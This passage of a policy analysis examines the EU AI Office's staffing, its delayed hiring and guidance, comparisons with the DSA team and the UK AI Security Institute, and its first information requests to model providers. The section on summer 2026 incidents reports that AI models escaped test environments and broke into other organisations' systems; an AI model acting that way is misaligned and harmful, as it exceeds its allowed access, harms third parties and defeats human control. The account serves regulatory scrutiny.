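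The search for a scientific adviser took even longer. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked for candidates inside the EU institutions. Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable AI scientist, and that the Office would struggle to attract other experts without a respected leader. They noted that the UK and the US had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers.

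The Commission's search for a lead scientific adviser supported their first point. It found nobody suitable inside the institutions and opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up to external candidates*. The advert, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024), required EU citizenship and at least 15 years' professional experience, and set an application deadline of 13 December 2024.

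Five months later the post was still open, although the Commission had received "dozens of applications", according to Kroet. This seems to be the only indication of how many people applied for any job at the Office. Lack of interest alone does not explain the delay, though many applicants may have been unsuitable.

The Commission eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on mathematical methods for verifying and controlling systems with random behaviour. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment in about August 2026, as enforcement was beginning and about 20 months after the deadline. Abate was the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted, but he was appointed too late to shape the Office's first rounds of hiring.

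A2 had a head from the start, but in November 2025 the Commission named Gross director for enabling and emerging technologies, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). Gross was by then also deputy director of the AI Office. The Office would therefore lose one of its most experienced managers, probably before its powers to investigate and fine model providers began.

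## Comparisons with other regulators and the enforcement record

Slow hiring and empty posts matter only if the AI Office needs more people than it has. The Commission said the Office had enough staff for its original tasks but did not show a workload calculation. Critics have mostly based their own numbers on staffing at other bodies.

### The targets of 200 and 160

In December 2024, Voss called for more than 200 staff in units A2 and A3 by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised 200 people by the same date for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), and Voss wanted "the same ambition" for AI. He expected the most advanced models to need most of the staff, because the Office would have to understand every systemic risk, the market and the law while keeping pace with the technology.

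Voss argues for equal treatment and did not count the providers, models or likely cases. The figure of 200 was also only a target for the DSA team. Even so, the DSA team is probably the best comparison, because it has the same employer as the AI Office and also investigates large foreign technology companies. If the Commission could plan for 200 people there, its pay scales and nationality rules don't fully explain why it planned for so few on AI.

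Voss's deadline was unrealistic, however. If the two units had about 30 people when he wrote, he was asking them to recruit about 170 more in a year, and they gained roughly 42 in the next 19 months. Their 72 staff in July 2026 were just over a third of his target.

According to Lawfare, Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended a lower target with a later deadline, at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the number is better treated as another opinion on the size of the shortage than as a measured need. The target looks achievable, since A2 and A3 would reach 160 people around the start of 2030 if they kept growing at their recent pace of about 26 a year. However, some of those people would have to supervise the AI systems that the Digital Omnibus added.

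Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the whole Office to about 160. At the end of July 2026 it had 145.

Comparing headcounts also leaves out the DSA team's advantage in experience. Lawfare pointed out that the team's staff had years of experience enforcing EU competition law. A2 can recruit lawyers with the same background, but A3 has no comparable group to recruit from, since nobody had enforced rules like these against AI developers before.

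The two teams' work now overlaps because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. Uuk summarised an analysis of the consequences by Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, who sees the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, although it does not regulate how developers build or train models. She recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments, which might save the AI Office some work on the chatbot but probably very little on the model behind it.

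### The comparison with the UK

Voss also compared the Office with the UK AISI, a government institute that tests advanced models. He wrote that the institute had over 150 staff and therefore "five times the capacity of the EU". He divided the institute's entire staff by the about 30 people in the AI Office who worked on the AI Act, and counting different groups of staff would give a very different ratio.

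| UK AISI | AI Office | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Over 150, all staff (December 2024) | About 30, working on the AI Act (December 2024) | 5 |
| Over 150, all staff (December 2024) | About 85, all staff (December 2024) | 1.8 |
| About 250, all staff (August 2025) | More than 125, all staff (autumn 2025) | 2 |
| About 250, all staff (August 2025) | 72, in A2 and A3 (July 2026) | 3.5 |
| About 90, technical staff (August 2025) | 38, in A3 (July 2026) | 2.4 |

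The two ratios that use total staff make the Office look stronger than it is, because many of those people fund research or promote the use of AI. The last row is probably the fairest comparison of capacity to test models, but it is still rough because the figures are eleven months apart and not everyone in A3 is an engineer.

The budget comparison is weaker. Transformer, citing the Centre for Future Generations, reported that the institute started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million. At the article's exchange rates, the institute's sum is about two and a half times as large. But Transformer does not give the period for either sum. If one covers a single year and the other several, the real gap could be much larger or smaller.

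The two bodies also do different jobs. No law obliges the institute to examine a particular model or to act on what it finds. The AI Office must enforce the AI Act, so it needs lawyers who can defend its decisions in court and staff who can read the documents of every provider on the EU market. The Act also reduces the amount of testing the Office has to do itself, because providers of the most capable models must run their own evaluations and the Office can appoint outside experts. An enforcer might well need fewer engineers than the institute and many more lawyers.

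Britain assembled about 90 technical staff within roughly two years of launching its institute in 2023, which shows that a European government can hire at that pace. The figures don't establish how many people the Office needs. Transformer's explanations for the hiring include pay above normal civil service levels, looser nationality rules and, according to the institute's chair Ian Hogarth, freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. Uuk told Transformer that, given the British institute's size and lack of regulatory duties, it was "hard to understand why the EU AI Office is much less ambitious".

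### Late guidance and a late forum

Until August 2026 the Office could not fine model providers, so critics judged it largely by whether its guidance arrived on time. In December 2024, Voss complained that companies and other interested parties had waited months for a template for the public summary of training content that the Act required providers to publish from August 2025. He also objected that the Commission had opened its consultation on prohibited AI practices only three months before the prohibitions took effect. That left little time to collect replies, write guidelines and let companies adapt to them.

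The Code of Practice was due in May 2025, but the Commission published it in July, weeks before the duties it covers began to apply. Voss had credited the Office with setting a global standard through the code, but said only a small team was working on it.

The Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and national authorities on applying the Act, was also delayed. Applications closed in September 2025. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society organisations and researchers protested to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The Commission announced the forum's appointment on 1 June 2026, about nine months after applications closed. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the Scientific Panel of outside experts at the same time, two months before the Office might need their help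 with a case.

A staff shortage could plausibly have delayed the template and the consultation, because a few more lawyers can draft a document faster. It explains the delays to the code and the forum less well, because the code had to be acceptable to companies that were free not to sign it, and the choice of forum members is partly political. Voss did not link any of the delays he listed to a particular vacancy.

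### The first information requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative, and read the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have their documents ready. He thought the requests' title, "Simple request for information", made them sound easier than they were. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their heavier duties.

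*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The questions covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers and monitoring of models after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

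Lawfare argued in May that the Office could establish a routine standard of supervision by questioning every signatory of the Code of Practice, while waiting for something to go wrong would suggest that it meant only to react. The Office contacted more than 30 companies in its first month, which is close to what Lawfare favoured and counts against the view that it had too few staff to begin.

But sending questions takes less work than judging the answers. If everyone in A2 and A3 worked only on the answers, the Office would have between two and three people per company. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Uuk, quoted by Soares, called them necessary but "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

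### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Google disclosed a similar case in September. These incidents were the Office's first serious test, almost as soon as it had enforcement powers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Office sent the requests in October and wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Office staff must therefore have read the first documents closely enough to see what was missing.

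On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the Commission's work an investigation, but the Commission has used more careful language. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 6 December). At that point, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company or fined them.

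Soares also reported that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May 2026, although the Act required it to. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so a larger staff could not have produced a penalty at the time. More staff might have noticed the missing report sooner, but Soares does not say how the Commission learned of it.

### Explanations other than staffing

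The absence of fines so far is weak evidence that the AI Office is understaffed, because four months is a short time in which to bring a case. The DSA's main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Lawfare noted that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, the AI Office will have taken four or five months from the start of its powers. That would be a respectable pace for a smaller team with newer rules, even allowing for the year of informal contact with providers that came first.

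Political caution may also have slowed enforcement. According to Uuk's summary of a September New York Times article based on more than 20 interviews, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because they feared it would harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Worries about competitiveness had already slowed the Act's implementation. The newspaper also blamed limits on staff and budget, and said that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. It did not separate the effects of these causes, which is hard to do because the politicians who worry about the consequences of regulation also decide how many regulators to fund.

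Voss raised the subject again in autumn 2026, in a Politico podcast recorded after the incidents. According to Uuk's summary, he said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Voss belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, so this was more than routine opposition. The summary contains no new staffing target, and his complaint had broadened from the number of staff to the way the Commission works. He also said that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI, an issue he had led on in Parliament.

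Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the Office had the legal powers to act but needed political backing, money and technical expertise from the Commission to use them immediately.

The Commission's public replies have mostly concerned the law. In September a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. On 9 October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Neither statement addresses Benifei's criticism, because the Commission could have adequate rules and still have too few staff to enforce them.

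The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers told reporters in October that this put these incidents beyond the Office's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had reached no clear consensus on whether the rules covered them. The Act regulates products, and much of it depends on whether a company has placed something on the market. An order to withdraw a model from the EU market achieves little if the company never placed it on that market.

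The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's summer incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents might not be.

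Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the Office could check whether companies were keeping their promises under the Code of Practice, which would avoid part of this dispute. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. The Office would still need staff who can tell whether a new safeguard works.

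More staff would not remove the exemption. If the Commission's reading is wrong, even 200 people could not lawfully fine a company for an incident that the Act does not cover. If the law is only unclear, staffing matters more, because A2's lawyers would have to connect each incident to a duty that already applied and defend that argument against companies with far larger legal budgets. So far the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic only for information, which takes A3's engineers much less work than fully evaluating a model.
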